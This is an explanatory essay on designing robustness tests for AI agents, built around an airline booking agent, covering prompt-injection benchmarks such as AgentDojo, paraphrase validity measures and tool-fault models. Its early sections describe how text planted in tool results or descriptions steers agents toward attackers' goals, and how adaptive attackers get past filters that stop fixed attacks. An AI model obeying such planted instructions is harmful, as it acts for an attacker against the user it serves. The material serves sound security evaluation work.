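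After each run, a program checks the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because planted instructions that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The two checks correspond to the two kinds of requirement. The user's task has a particular right outcome, so the information needed to complete it must survive the attack. The agent should never carry out the attacker's goal for that user, however persuasive the planted text. The team also runs each user task without an attack, which exposes any agent that stays safe by doing nothing.

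For the airline, the channel might be a medical certificate that a customer uploads to support an insurance claim. The test would let the certificate contain any text but keep the booking and the policy fixed.

An agent's resistance to attacks through one channel may be a poor guide to its resistance through another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed the same text either in a tool's result or in the tool's description, and ran 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that looked safer in one channel looked less safe in the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Most models showed much smaller gaps. Testing only tool results understated the higher of a model's two rates by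 a median of 1.4 percentage points. An airline that writes all its own tools could reasonably leave descriptions out of its test, but it shouldn't then claim that its agent resists prompt injection in general.

Even after limiting the channel, testers must decide how to word the rest of the test. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that doesn't measure the distance between the original and changed versions. They call a change "threat-preserving" if it alters only what the agent sees. The new wording can differ in meaning from the old, but the environment, the attacker's objective, the definition of a violation, the criterion for success and the scoring must stay the same.

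In one benchmark, some malicious tools had names that revealed their purpose, such as "DNSPoisoning". When the researchers substituted neutral names, the attack success rate rose by 11.67 percentage points against GPT-5-mini and 13.21 against Claude Haiku 4.5. On AgentDojo, they gave ordinary tools alarming names and descriptions. The attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini changed by only half a point, well within the margin of error, but the model's success on ordinary tasks that needed those tools fell by 5.36 points. Karamchandani and colleagues add that a name is part of the attack if the attacker picks it, but if the benchmark's designer picks it, a change in the score shows how far the result depends on the designer's wording.

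### Limiting what the attacker knows and spends

Debenedetti and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge. Correct details about the user and the model raised the success rate against GPT-4o only slightly, from 45.8% to 47.7%, but a wrong guess about either one cut the rate roughly in half. Giving the attacker these details in a test therefore helps the attack mainly by removing the risk of a wrong guess.

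What the attacker can learn about the defence matters more. AgentDojo's designers intended others to add new attacks, but many developers have tested their defences only against its fixed attack texts. Ma and colleagues built an attacker that adapts. It can write in one place that the agent will read, but it doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask. It has a limited number of attempts and sees only whether they succeed. Across ten defences and five models, the fixed texts often made the defences look much better than they were. One filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. Some of the defences that restrict what an agent may do, instead of trying to recognise malicious text, held up better.

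Many image defences withstood fixed attacks but failed against attackers who adapted, so recent agent scores on fixed attacks should be read with care. In tests for *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models with no added defence resisted AgentDojo's standard attack in all 20 of the banking pairs tried, each combining a user task with an injected one. Twenty trials without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The attack also dates from 2024, so developers have had ample time to train against it. The result is good evidence of progress on that attack, but weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

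The effort an attack takes can also serve as a limit. Computer security has long rated systems by their work factor, the effort needed to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models by plotting an attack's success against the computing power it uses. A simpler measure is the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from a document that Anthropic published with a model in February 2026. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

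If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The measured rate rises more slowly, which suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others. A test therefore needs to state how many attempts it allows, and the success rate over that many attempts has to be measured, not calculated from the rate for one. The airline might get a realistic number from its own controls. If it suspends an account after five suspicious messages, five attempts per account is a sensible start, although a determined attacker could open more accounts.

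Limits on knowledge and cost make sense only for attackers, not for accidents such as typing mistakes and stalled servers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns systems that predict the effects of actions, recommends describing the operating conditions for tests of accidents "without inventing an attacker". For the airline, this would mean stating how varied the customers' messages are, which failures the tools produce and how serious a mistake would be. The idea of a channel still applies, since accidents also reach the agent by particular routes.

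### A small edit can grow

An altered image differs from the original by a fixed amount, but the difference between an agent's altered and original inputs can grow or shrink during a run, because the agent's actions affect what it reads next.

Suppose an agent finds the right booking at once in the original run, and we then change one character of the reference the customer gives. The agent's lookup now returns nothing, so it asks for a surname, gets two bookings and has to work out which one the customer means. The new history contains different tool results and an extra question and answer. The agent also has an opportunity to cancel the wrong flight, which it didn't have in the original run. Another agent given the same one-character edit might ignore the reference and search by the customer's account, in which case it would get the same record as before and the mistake would have no further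 effect.

Limiting the size of the original edit would limit later differences only if small changes always led to small changes. Even if each step could at most double the difference between two histories, an edit of size ε could grow to 2¹⁰ε, about a thousand times its original size, in ten steps. Many tools don't have even that limit. For example, a lookup returns a full record for the right reference and an error for a reference that is one character off.

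The agent's choices also affect how much of a perturbation it encounters. If a tester plants text in an email that the agent never opens, the agent has not been attacked. An agent that reads every message in the inbox may encounter the same text several times. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this may be because the attacker controls a large share of what the tools return there. Two agents can therefore encounter different amounts of a perturbation in the same test, so a tester comparing them should record what each one read.

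A test can expose every agent to the same amount of perturbation by fixing in advance what the agents read. InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection, gives the model a single prepared tool result containing the attack and checks what the model does next. This makes comparisons cleaner, but Debenedetti and colleagues object that it doesn't test the agent's planning. The agent in the airline example would never reach the choice between two bookings, where the one-character mistake could cause harm.

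## Can a paraphrase be kept within a bound?

Customers can ask for the same cancellation in countless ways, so testers often reword a request and check whether the agent still does the right thing. To make sure that the new wording leaves the right outcome unchanged, they could try to set a bound such as

d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d is some measure of the distance between the original request x and the new one x′. The bound works only if d puts every faithful rewording closer to x than any request for something else. Tramèr and colleagues showed how hard this is to achieve for images, and the usual measures for text don't achieve it either.

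### Six measures and their mistakes

Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Word overlap is the number of words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words they contain between them. For embedding similarity, a neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v:

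cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. Testers can also ask a language model or a person whether two requests mean the same thing.

Each of these can rank a different request closer to the original than a faithful rewording.

| Measure | Original request | Ranked closer, but a different request | Ranked further away, but the same request |
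|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Cancel my flight on 12 May | Cancel my flight on 13 May | Please call off the trip I have booked for May 12 |
| Word overlap | Move me from the Denver flight to the Boston flight | Move me from the Boston flight to the Denver flight | Switch me to Boston instead of Denver |
| Embedding similarity | Cancel only if I get at least $400 back | Cancel only if I get at least $40 back | Keep the booking unless the refund would be $400 or more |
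| Entailment, from the original to the new request | Cancel my Friday and Sunday flights | Cancel my Friday flight | Cancel booking K7QX2P |
| Language model that sees only the two texts | Cancel my flight to Heathrow | Cancel my London flight | Cancel the flight I booked on Monday |
| People who rate similarity | Cancel flight 1482 | Cancel flight 1428 | I no longer need 1482, so please drop it |

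The first two rows follow from the definitions. For example, changing 12 May to 13 May takes one edit in 26 characters. The reversed request to change flights has a word overlap of 1, compared with 0.36 for the faithful rewording. The other four rows illustrate likely mistakes rather than measured scores. Booking K7QX2P contains only the Friday and Sunday flights. The customer flying to Heathrow booked that flight on Monday and also has a flight to Gatwick, so "my London flight" could mean either.

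Word order can mislead even models trained to recognise paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents over 108,000 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT, a leading language model of the time, was over 90% accurate on ordinary questions after training on them, but only 33% accurate on these pairs. Training on 12,000 of the pairs raised its accuracy to 85%.

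Embeddings have a similar weakness. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that treats a rewritten instruction as equivalent to the original if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. The program accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The 56 scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no threshold could have separated them. The program did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities. *Sentence Smith* (2025), which tested other kinds of change, found that embeddings failed most often on antonyms and negation.

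This happens partly because people can reverse an instruction by changing one word, but replace nearly every word to rephrase it thoroughly. The problem is worse in long messages, where one changed word is a smaller part of the whole. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, while harmlessly changing "may" to "may very well" gave 0.96.

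Embeddings contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. But the best threshold depended on how many words the texts shared, so no single threshold worked well. The audit was small, with one annotator and one deployed program.

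Entailment models did no better on new material. The one Frias tried ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones 83% of the time on one set of texts but only 53% on a separately written set, where guessing would give 50%. Requiring entailment in both directions would exclude the request that drops the Sunday flight. It would also exclude the one that uses the booking number, because the text doesn't show which flights the booking contains.

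Language models judge paraphrases better than a cosine limit does. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) used one model to write about 2,000 paraphrases of instructions to a robot and another to check them. It also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.55. Of the 118 rejected paraphrases, the judge caught 115 and the cosine limit caught 3. For example, the judge rejected a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.93 because "drop" does not mean the same as placing something carefully.

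Human judgment is the usual standard for checking the other measures, but it depends on what people are asked and what information they are given. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) recommends asking whether the change preserved the meaning rather than how "similar" the two texts are, because people may call texts similar when they differ by only a few words.

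Whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning may depend on something outside the text. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three people compared 328 paraphrased instructions for a household agent with the originals and disagreed about 39. The researchers then checked those 39 against the objects in the simulated household. They judged 30 equivalent, but in 8 it was unclear which object the paraphrase meant. The last one replaced "fork" with "tine", and they counted it as a failure. Similarly, an airline's testers would have to check the customer's bookings to know whether "my London flight" refers to only one flight.

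### How small changes add up

If B asks for the same thing as A, and C asks for the same thing as B, then C asks for the same thing as A. Closeness doesn't work this way. If each rewording moves the request by at most ε, then n rewordings can move it by as much as nε. Consider this chain:

1. Cancel my Friday flight and refund my card.
2. Cancel my Friday flight and give me my money back.
3. Cancel my Friday flight and reimburse me.
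4. Cancel my Friday flight and compensate me.
5. I want compensation for my Friday flight.

The second message no longer says where the money should go, the fourth could mean a travel voucher, and the fifth doesn't ask for a cancellation at all, though a hurried reader might accept every step. An agent that responds to the fifth by opening a compensation claim and leaving the booking alone has done what the customer asked, but an oracle that checks for a cancelled booking would fail it. Even if each step had a 98% chance of preserving the task, only about 82% of ten-step chains would preserve it throughout.

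Experiments with repeated rewording gave mixed results. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles under instructions to preserve the full meaning. The texts quickly became less like the originals, especially when several models took turns. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that for most models, similarity to the original dropped at first and then stayed about level, with a slight tendency to alternate between two versions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) includes examples of both patterns. All three papers relied on automatic similarity scores, which don't measure how often rewording would have changed a task.

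Testers can avoid most of this drift by writing each variant from the original request. If a program revises a paraphrase step by step to find one that makes the agent fail, it should compare every candidate with the original, not with the previous step.

### What people made of altered texts

Researchers who attacked text classifiers between 2018 and 2021 often relied on similarity limits. The classifiers are now old, but the studies of how people read the altered texts are still useful.

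Morris and colleagues examined two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 meant "agree". The two programs' average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. In one film review, "riveting" had become "baffling" and "ride" had become "motorbike".

They then chose new limits to match human ratings. Swapped words needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, whole texts needed at least 0.98, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The average ratings on three sets of reviews rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across five datasets, one attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Removing the grammar checker made little difference, so the similarity limits caused most of the fall.

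The limits also affected which attack seemed better. The first program had more reported successes than the second, but its limits were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, the second program's way of searching for replacements worked slightly better.

However, a limit of 0.98 would probably exclude many good paraphrases, so part of the fall in attack success may come from removing difficult but valid texts. The accepted paraphrases in the robot study had average cosines between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on how thoroughly the model had reworded the instruction. That study used a different embedding network, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

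Changes written by people aren't always valid. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to fool a classifier by changing single words in film reviews. The participants could see the classifier's response to each change and were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact. They succeeded on 49% of the reviews, but other readers found that only 58% of the successful versions still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four automated attacks. One participant had changed "dullest" to "simplest". The pressure to fool the classifier and the rule against rephrasing whole sentences may have led participants to accept poor substitutes.

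The largest of these studies also shows why testers should measure how people read the original texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people texts altered by nine automated attacks. The participants disagreed with the expected label on 28% of the altered texts, but also on 11% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points. Agreement with the expected label varied widely by attack, from 55% for the two worst to 88% for the best.

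Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relationship between the number of changed words and whether people still gave the expected label, though texts with more changes seemed less clear and more suspicious. Limiting the number of edits would therefore have made the texts read better without making them more valid.

These studies dealt mainly with sentiment, which stays the same under many changes that would make an airline request wrong. If a paraphrase changes the flight number in a complaint, the complaint is still negative, but an agent that acts on it may cancel the wrong flight. On the other hand, many changes of tone that would alter a review's sentiment make no difference to a cancellation. Human judges therefore have to know which details matter for the task.

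### Two changes of the same size

If distance measured severity well, two changes of the same size should be about equally likely to alter an agent's answer. Zhang and Guo (2026) tested this in *AgentDiff* with five kinds of change. They call paraphrases and synonym swaps "meaning-bearing" because these change the words that carry the content, although both are supposed to preserve the meaning. The other three, which they call presentation changes, reorder sentences, alter the layout or add an irrelevant sentence.

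The study tested ten models on benchmarks of school mathematics, competition mathematics and questions that require evidence from several documents. Each model either reasoned step by step or alternated between reasoning and actions. Each combination of model, benchmark and working method formed one cell, which gave 60 cells. Eight more cells repeated earlier combinations with different paraphrase writers. The 68 cells covered 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 variants.

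For each kind of change, the inconsistency rate is the share of variants on which the agent's final answer differs from its answer to the original. The main result is the gap

Δ = (average rate for meaning-bearing changes) − (average rate for presentation changes).

To match severity, Zhang and Guo sorted each cell's variants into ten groups by edit distance and took equal numbers of both types from each group. The average gap was 19.69 percentage points, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Matching by word overlap, embedding distance or change in length gave gaps of 18.9 to 20.9 points. If the variants were valid, changes of equal size by any of these measures can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

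Zhang and Guo also recorded the steps that an eleventh model took in 1,800 runs. After a meaning-bearing change, its first action usually stayed the same, but from the second step on, its reasoning differed more from the original run than it did after a presentation change. Meaning-bearing changes also affected slightly more of the later steps, by 0.17 steps on average. They call this "stealth divergence" because a monitor that checked only the first action would miss it.

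The size of the gap is uncertain because the two kinds of change went through different checks. A small model with 3 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases and synonym swaps, and one with 7 billion judged whether the reworded questions still had the same answer. Fixed rules produced the presentation changes and checked that numbers, units and question words were intact. If the small models let through rewordings that changed the question, an agent would be right to change its answer, but the study would count this as inconsistency.

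Suppose that an agent changes its answer on 20% of valid variants of both types, and on every invalid one. If 10% of the rewordings are invalid, their inconsistency rate is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28,

which creates a gap of 8 points although the agent is no more sensitive to wording than to layout. About a quarter of the rewordings would have to be invalid to produce the whole 19.69 points. Bad paraphrases could therefore explain much of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

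Other results in the paper are also reasons for caution. A second model reviewed 1,486 of the 7-billion-parameter model's decisions and agreed with them only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Under the second model's verdicts, the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 cells. The average gap fell to 11.10 points when the Qwen models were left out, which implies an average of about 40 points in the 20 Qwen cells. The writer and the judge were also Qwen models. On the eleventh model, the average gap was about one point even in the four cells where Zhang and Guo had predicted a clear effect.

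Zhang and Guo also compared each answer with a single run of the original question, so chance variation between runs raises both inconsistency rates. Most of this noise cancels out of the difference between the rates, because both types of change are compared with the same original run. Each rate is still hard to interpret on its own, because a single original run doesn't show how often the agent would have changed its answer to an identical question.

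The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. It also comes from questions with short answers, not from tasks such as cancelling a booking, where the agent can ask the customer what they mean.

### When the scoring is too strict

A valid paraphrase can still lead to a false failure if the oracle accepts only the original wording. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) had a language model reword 200 requests from a well-known test in which a model has to choose the right tool and fill in its arguments. One of the researchers checked 50 of the rewordings and found no change of meaning.

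All nine models scored lower on the reworded requests, by between 7 and 17.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96.5% to 82.5%. But the scoring accepted only exact matches with a list of permitted values. One original request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and its rewording asked about "Miami,FL". Models sensibly passed "Miami, FL" to the weather tool. The scoring counted this as an error because the list contained "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL".

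Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values, and they attribute most of the failures to the scoring. If the same proportions apply to Llama's 14-point loss and all of those mismatches were harmless, only about 1.4 to 4.2 points would reflect a real sensitivity to wording. The true figure could be higher, since some of the mismatched values may have been wrong.

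They suggest comparing arguments by similarity of meaning instead of exact text. For an airline, this would bring back the problem with embeddings, because a loose comparison might treat Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, as the same place. A safer method is to look up what each value refers to. If "Miami, FL" and "MIA" both refer to the same airport, the oracle can accept either. Checking the final state of the database, as Yao and colleagues do in *τ-bench*, has the same advantage.

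### Paraphrases that make the task easier

Invalid paraphrases can also raise a score. "Cancel my Friday booking" might refer to a flight on Friday or a booking the customer made on Friday. A careful agent would check the records and, if both exist, ask which one the customer meant. If a language model rewrites the message as "Cancel the flight I'm taking on Friday", it removes the ambiguity, so the agent no longer has to resolve it.

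Chen, Liu and colleagues found signs of this effect while trying to detect ambiguous questions (*Detect Before You Disambiguate*, 2026). Their method makes small changes to a question by fixed rules, such as swapping a synonym, and measures how much a model's answers vary. More variation suggests that the question is ambiguous. When they used a language model to paraphrase the questions instead, the measured uncertainty on ambiguous questions fell below the level for unchanged questions. The method's score for ranking ambiguous questions above clear ones dropped from 0.708 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

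They suggest that a model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and so may remove the ambiguity. The comparison used one small vision model and one dataset. In a further test on four datasets, detection also weakened, by 0.013 to 0.040, when a language model applied the same fixed rules. Neither test shows directly that the paraphrases were clearer than the original questions. Language models may also write in a more standard style that makes other models' answers more consistent.

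Chen and colleagues report average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.999 as evidence that their changes preserved the questions. This evidence is weak, because replacing "withhold" with "administer" scored 0.96 in Frias's audit even though it reverses the meaning.

A paraphrase can even solve part of the problem. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a mathematics question about someone who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two. The paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", so the tested model no longer had to subtract. The correct answer was unchanged, so the paraphrase would have passed a check on the answer alone.

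### What invalid paraphrases do to a score

Let q be the share of variants that change the task, a the agent's success rate on the valid variants, and b the share of invalid variants on which it still produces the outcome that the oracle expects. The measured score is

S = (1 − q)a + qb.

If 10% of the variants are invalid, and the agent is right on 90% of the valid ones and matches the oracle on none of the others, then

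S = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81.

If its clean score is also 90%, the test reports a nine-point loss that doesn't exist.

Invalid variants can also put agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent is right on 88% of the valid variants but often ignores details in the message, so it produces the original outcome on half of the invalid ones. It scores 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.842 and beats the better agent. Reviewing only the failures and discarding the invalid ones would restore the right order, with the first agent back at 90% and the second at 88.6%. The second score would still be slightly too high because the test would still contain the invalid variants that this agent passed.

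Invalid variants lower worst-case scores more than they lower average scores. If each task has five variants and each variant independently has a 10% chance of being invalid, about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵) have five valid variants. If every invalid variant requires a different outcome from the one the oracle expects, an agent that did exactly what every message asked would have a worst-case score of about 59%.

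The studies that checked their paraphrases mostly report error rates far below 10%. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 50 pairs of each type of machine-written change and found none that altered the intent. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a language model rejected 5 of 2,400 altered questions, or 0.2%. The audit that found the pen pal example compared the numbers in 400 paraphrases with those in the originals. Thirteen paraphrases (3.25%) had changed a number, and 6 stopped mid-sentence.

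The low rates may understate the true ones. Finding no errors in 50 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. In *Brittlebench*, the model rejected 0.2% of the changes, but it disagreed with the human annotators on 6% of the items that both had checked, so the true rate of invalid changes could be much higher. Testers who want to report a loss of two or three points need humans to check more items than most of these studies did.

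### Fixing the details instead of the distance

Testers can instead list the details that determine the right outcome and require every paraphrase to preserve them. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) does this for instructions to robots. It represents each instruction as

z = (action, object, relation, target, attribute)

and accepts a paraphrase x′ only if z(x′) = z(x). For the airline, the list might contain the action, the booking, the refund destination and any conditions. The wording can then change as much as the tester likes.

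This rule would stop the chain of requests at its second step, where the refund destination disappears. It would also work for the customer with two London flights if the tester looked up each description in the booking system. "My flight to Heathrow" and "the flight I booked on Monday" match the same record, but "my London flight" matches two. If the tester includes ambiguous requests, the oracle should mark a clarifying question as the correct response.

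The details still have to be extracted from each paraphrase, and a language model may make mistakes when extracting them. Telling the paraphrasing model to keep all of the original information, as Rabanser and colleagues did, reduces the risk of losing some, but the paraphrases still need to be checked. The list of details can also be incomplete. If it has no entry for "call me before you do anything", a paraphrase could drop that sentence and still pass the check.

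The same list can also produce tests in which the correct behaviour changes. The robot benchmark includes such tests, changing exactly one detail at a time and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes accordingly. A robot that fails may have ignored the new wording or may be unable to perform the new task, so the tester should also check the new task separately. For the airline, one such test would change Friday to Sunday, and the agent should then cancel the other flight. Without this test, an agent that always cancelled the first flight in the booking could pass every paraphrase of the Friday request.

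## Can tool failures and faulty tool results be bounded?

Text distance is as poor a measure of faulty tool results as it is of reworded requests. If a booking lookup returns a fare of $140 instead of $1400, only one character is missing, but the customer could lose 90% of the refund. If the lookup times out, the agent gets no record, but a second call may return it intact. Testers therefore limit how the tools may fail rather than how far a result's text may differ from the correct one. A complete description of how the tools may fail, called a fault model, specifies five things.

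| Part of the fault model | What it specifies | Example for the airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type | What the agent receives instead of the correct result | A timeout message |
| Rate | How often faults occur | On 20% of calls |
| Position | Where in the run they occur | On the first booking lookup |
| Duration | How long each one lasts | One call, or the rest of the run |
| Correlation | Whether one fault makes others more likely | The lookup and cancellation tools share a database, so they fail together |

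A fault model can include strict numerical bounds. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allows at most five random faults per task and at most two in a row on the same tool. These bounds resemble the 0-norm for images, which limits how many values an attacker may change but not how much each one changes. The limit on consecutive faults also guarantees that a third attempt will work, unless the test has deliberately blocked the tool for the whole run.

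Other fault models specify little more than a rate. For example, *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls at random with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3.

### What a 20% fault rate can mean

Suppose each call has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that a ten-call run has at least one fault is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

An agent can usually overcome these faults by retrying, because three attempts at the same call all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008).

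Faults are not independent during an outage. Let p be the chance that the first attempt fails, and r the chance that an attempt fails when the one before it has failed. All three attempts then fail with probability

p · r².

With p = 0.2, this is 0.8% if r is also 0.2, 5% if r is 0.5, and 20% if the outage lasts through all three attempts (r = 1).

The effect on a whole run is larger. The table below assumes an agent that needs ten results and makes up to three attempts at each. The average fault rate is 20% in every column.

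| | Independent faults | Outages that last through three attempts at one call | Outages that last for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one fault | 89% | 89% | 20% |
| Runs in which the agent gets all ten results | 92% | 11% | 80% |

The same agent could therefore score 92%, 11% or 80%, depending on a detail that a test with only a rate leaves out.

The fault rate also depends on where the tester counts faults. In the test by Rabanser and colleagues, the code around the tools recovers from most faults before they reach the agent, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2.1% of calls. At that rate, about 19% of ten-call runs have a visible fault, compared with 89% at the headline rate of 20%.

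A step limit can make some runs impossible to complete. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,040 tasks generated from a library of 30 simulated tools. Its error models have adjustable settings for how often tools fail and in what way, and cover five types of error, including timeouts, invalid inputs and calculation errors. The paper sets the base success rate of a tool call to 0.8 and allows ten turns per task. If an agent can make one call per turn and a task needs eight successful calls, even a perfect agent would finish only 68% of the time.

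In their main results, models completed 51.4% of tasks on average when the instructions gave only the basic information, and 62.1% when they also included a plan computed to maximise the expected success rate with unreliable tools. The tools were unreliable in both cases, so the difference reflects how much a good plan helps, not how much the tool faults lowered the success rate.

### Where in the run a fault occurs

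If faults occur at random, agents that make more calls encounter more of them. At a 20% fault rate, an agent that makes 5 calls has a 67% chance of encountering at least one fault, and one that makes 15 calls has a 96% chance. The test is therefore harder for agents that make extra calls to check their results.

Luck can also hide the difference between good and bad decisions. Chen and colleagues note that an agent that retries everything may look robust because a fault happened to clear, while a sensible agent may fail because the fault happened to persist. They therefore decide before each run whether the original tool will keep working apart from random faults, the agent must switch to another tool, or no tool can complete the task. They use the impossible tasks only in training, because the benchmarks they build on give no credit for stopping correctly.

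Testers can also set in advance where the fault occurs. Zhou and colleagues put it on the first call of every run. The ToolMaze benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assigns each fault to a chosen step of the task. If several tools can do that step, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, and the others keep working. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by happening to choose a working tool, and every model gets the same faulty response.

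An agent can safely repeat a lookup that times out, but repeating an action such as a payment could pay twice, because the money may already have moved and only the confirmation may be missing. The published pseudocode for *Bench2Robust* leaves the database unchanged after every announced failure, which makes retrying safe. To test for double payments, testers need a second kind of timeout in which the action succeeds but the reply gets lost. A careful agent would then check the account before trying again.

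### Announced and silent faults

Timeouts, rate limits and malformed replies are announced faults, because the agent can see that something went wrong. In a silent fault, the tool returns a normal-looking result that is out of date, incomplete or wrong.

ToolMaze compares tool failures and faulty tool results directly. Zhu and colleagues made 400 tasks with 270 simulated tools and ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, for 2,000 versions in all. The four kinds were announced or silent faults that affected either one call or every call to the tool. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or correctly stopped because there was none. The averages below cover nine models, whose prompts included a warning that tools might fail.

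| | Fault on one call | Lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Recovery was much harder when faults were silent rather than announced, and also when they lasted rather than being temporary. A lasting announced fault was only about ten points easier to recover from than a silent one that a single retry would have fixed.

The warning also made a large difference, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 5.75% to 27.75% on tasks with a silent fault on one call. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only on tasks with faults, so their experiment doesn't show whether it also makes agents distrust correct tool results.

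*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison. It takes recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows and stops each one at a result that affects the outcome. The agent then continues from three versions of the history, one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an obvious failure. This gives 167 matched sets, or 501 tests. Across ten models, plausible wrong values cut the success rate to roughly half its level with the correct value, and were consistently harder for agents than obvious failures. Because the three histories are otherwise the same, the fault is the likely cause of the difference.

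*RITE* also shows that noticing an error isn't enough to complete a task. Adding a simple checker led agents to notice more errors and refetch more values, but they completed only slightly more tasks.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite order. Qwen3-4B, a small model, completed 6% of tasks with server errors and 12% with timeouts, but 29% with stale values and 34% with factual errors. This is probably because announced faults in their test prevent the action, while silent ones let it go ahead and alter only the reply. A random silent error may also affect a detail that the task doesn't need, whereas the errors in *RITE* affect values that later steps use. Whether silent faults are harder therefore depends on where the tester puts them.

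### Changes to a tool's interface

A tool can also change while still working correctly. Its developers may rename a field, change a unit or add another tool. The agent gets an error message if the booking tool rejects the old field name, but it may not detect the change if the tool starts returning fares in cents instead of dollars.

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, include interface changes in a benchmark called ToolBench-X. It has 1,106 tasks and five types of hazard:

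- **Specification drift:** the tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name.
- **Invocation error:** the agent's call loses or garbles an argument on its way to the tool.
- **Execution failure:** the call arrives, but the tool times out or crashes.
- **Output drift:** the right value comes back in an unexpected form, such as "1,400 USD" instead of 1400.
- **Cross-source conflict:** several tools return incomplete or inconsistent evidence.

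*AgentNoiseBench*, by their count, covers only execution failure and output drift.

Tian and colleagues tested 12 models, the best of which solved 51.3% of the tasks. On average, the models solved 58% of tasks with output drift (a right value in the wrong form), 42% of those with specification drift and 26% of those with invocation errors (calls that didn't reach the tool intact).

Interface changes, such as an airline renaming a field, usually last. *Bench2Robust* instead applies them at random on each call, so a change can appear on one call and vanish on the next. That can happen during a gradual rollout, when only some servers run the new version, but a test of an ordinary update should make the change once and keep it. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) includes interface drift among faults that testers can replay exactly, with fixed limits on steps, calls and retries.

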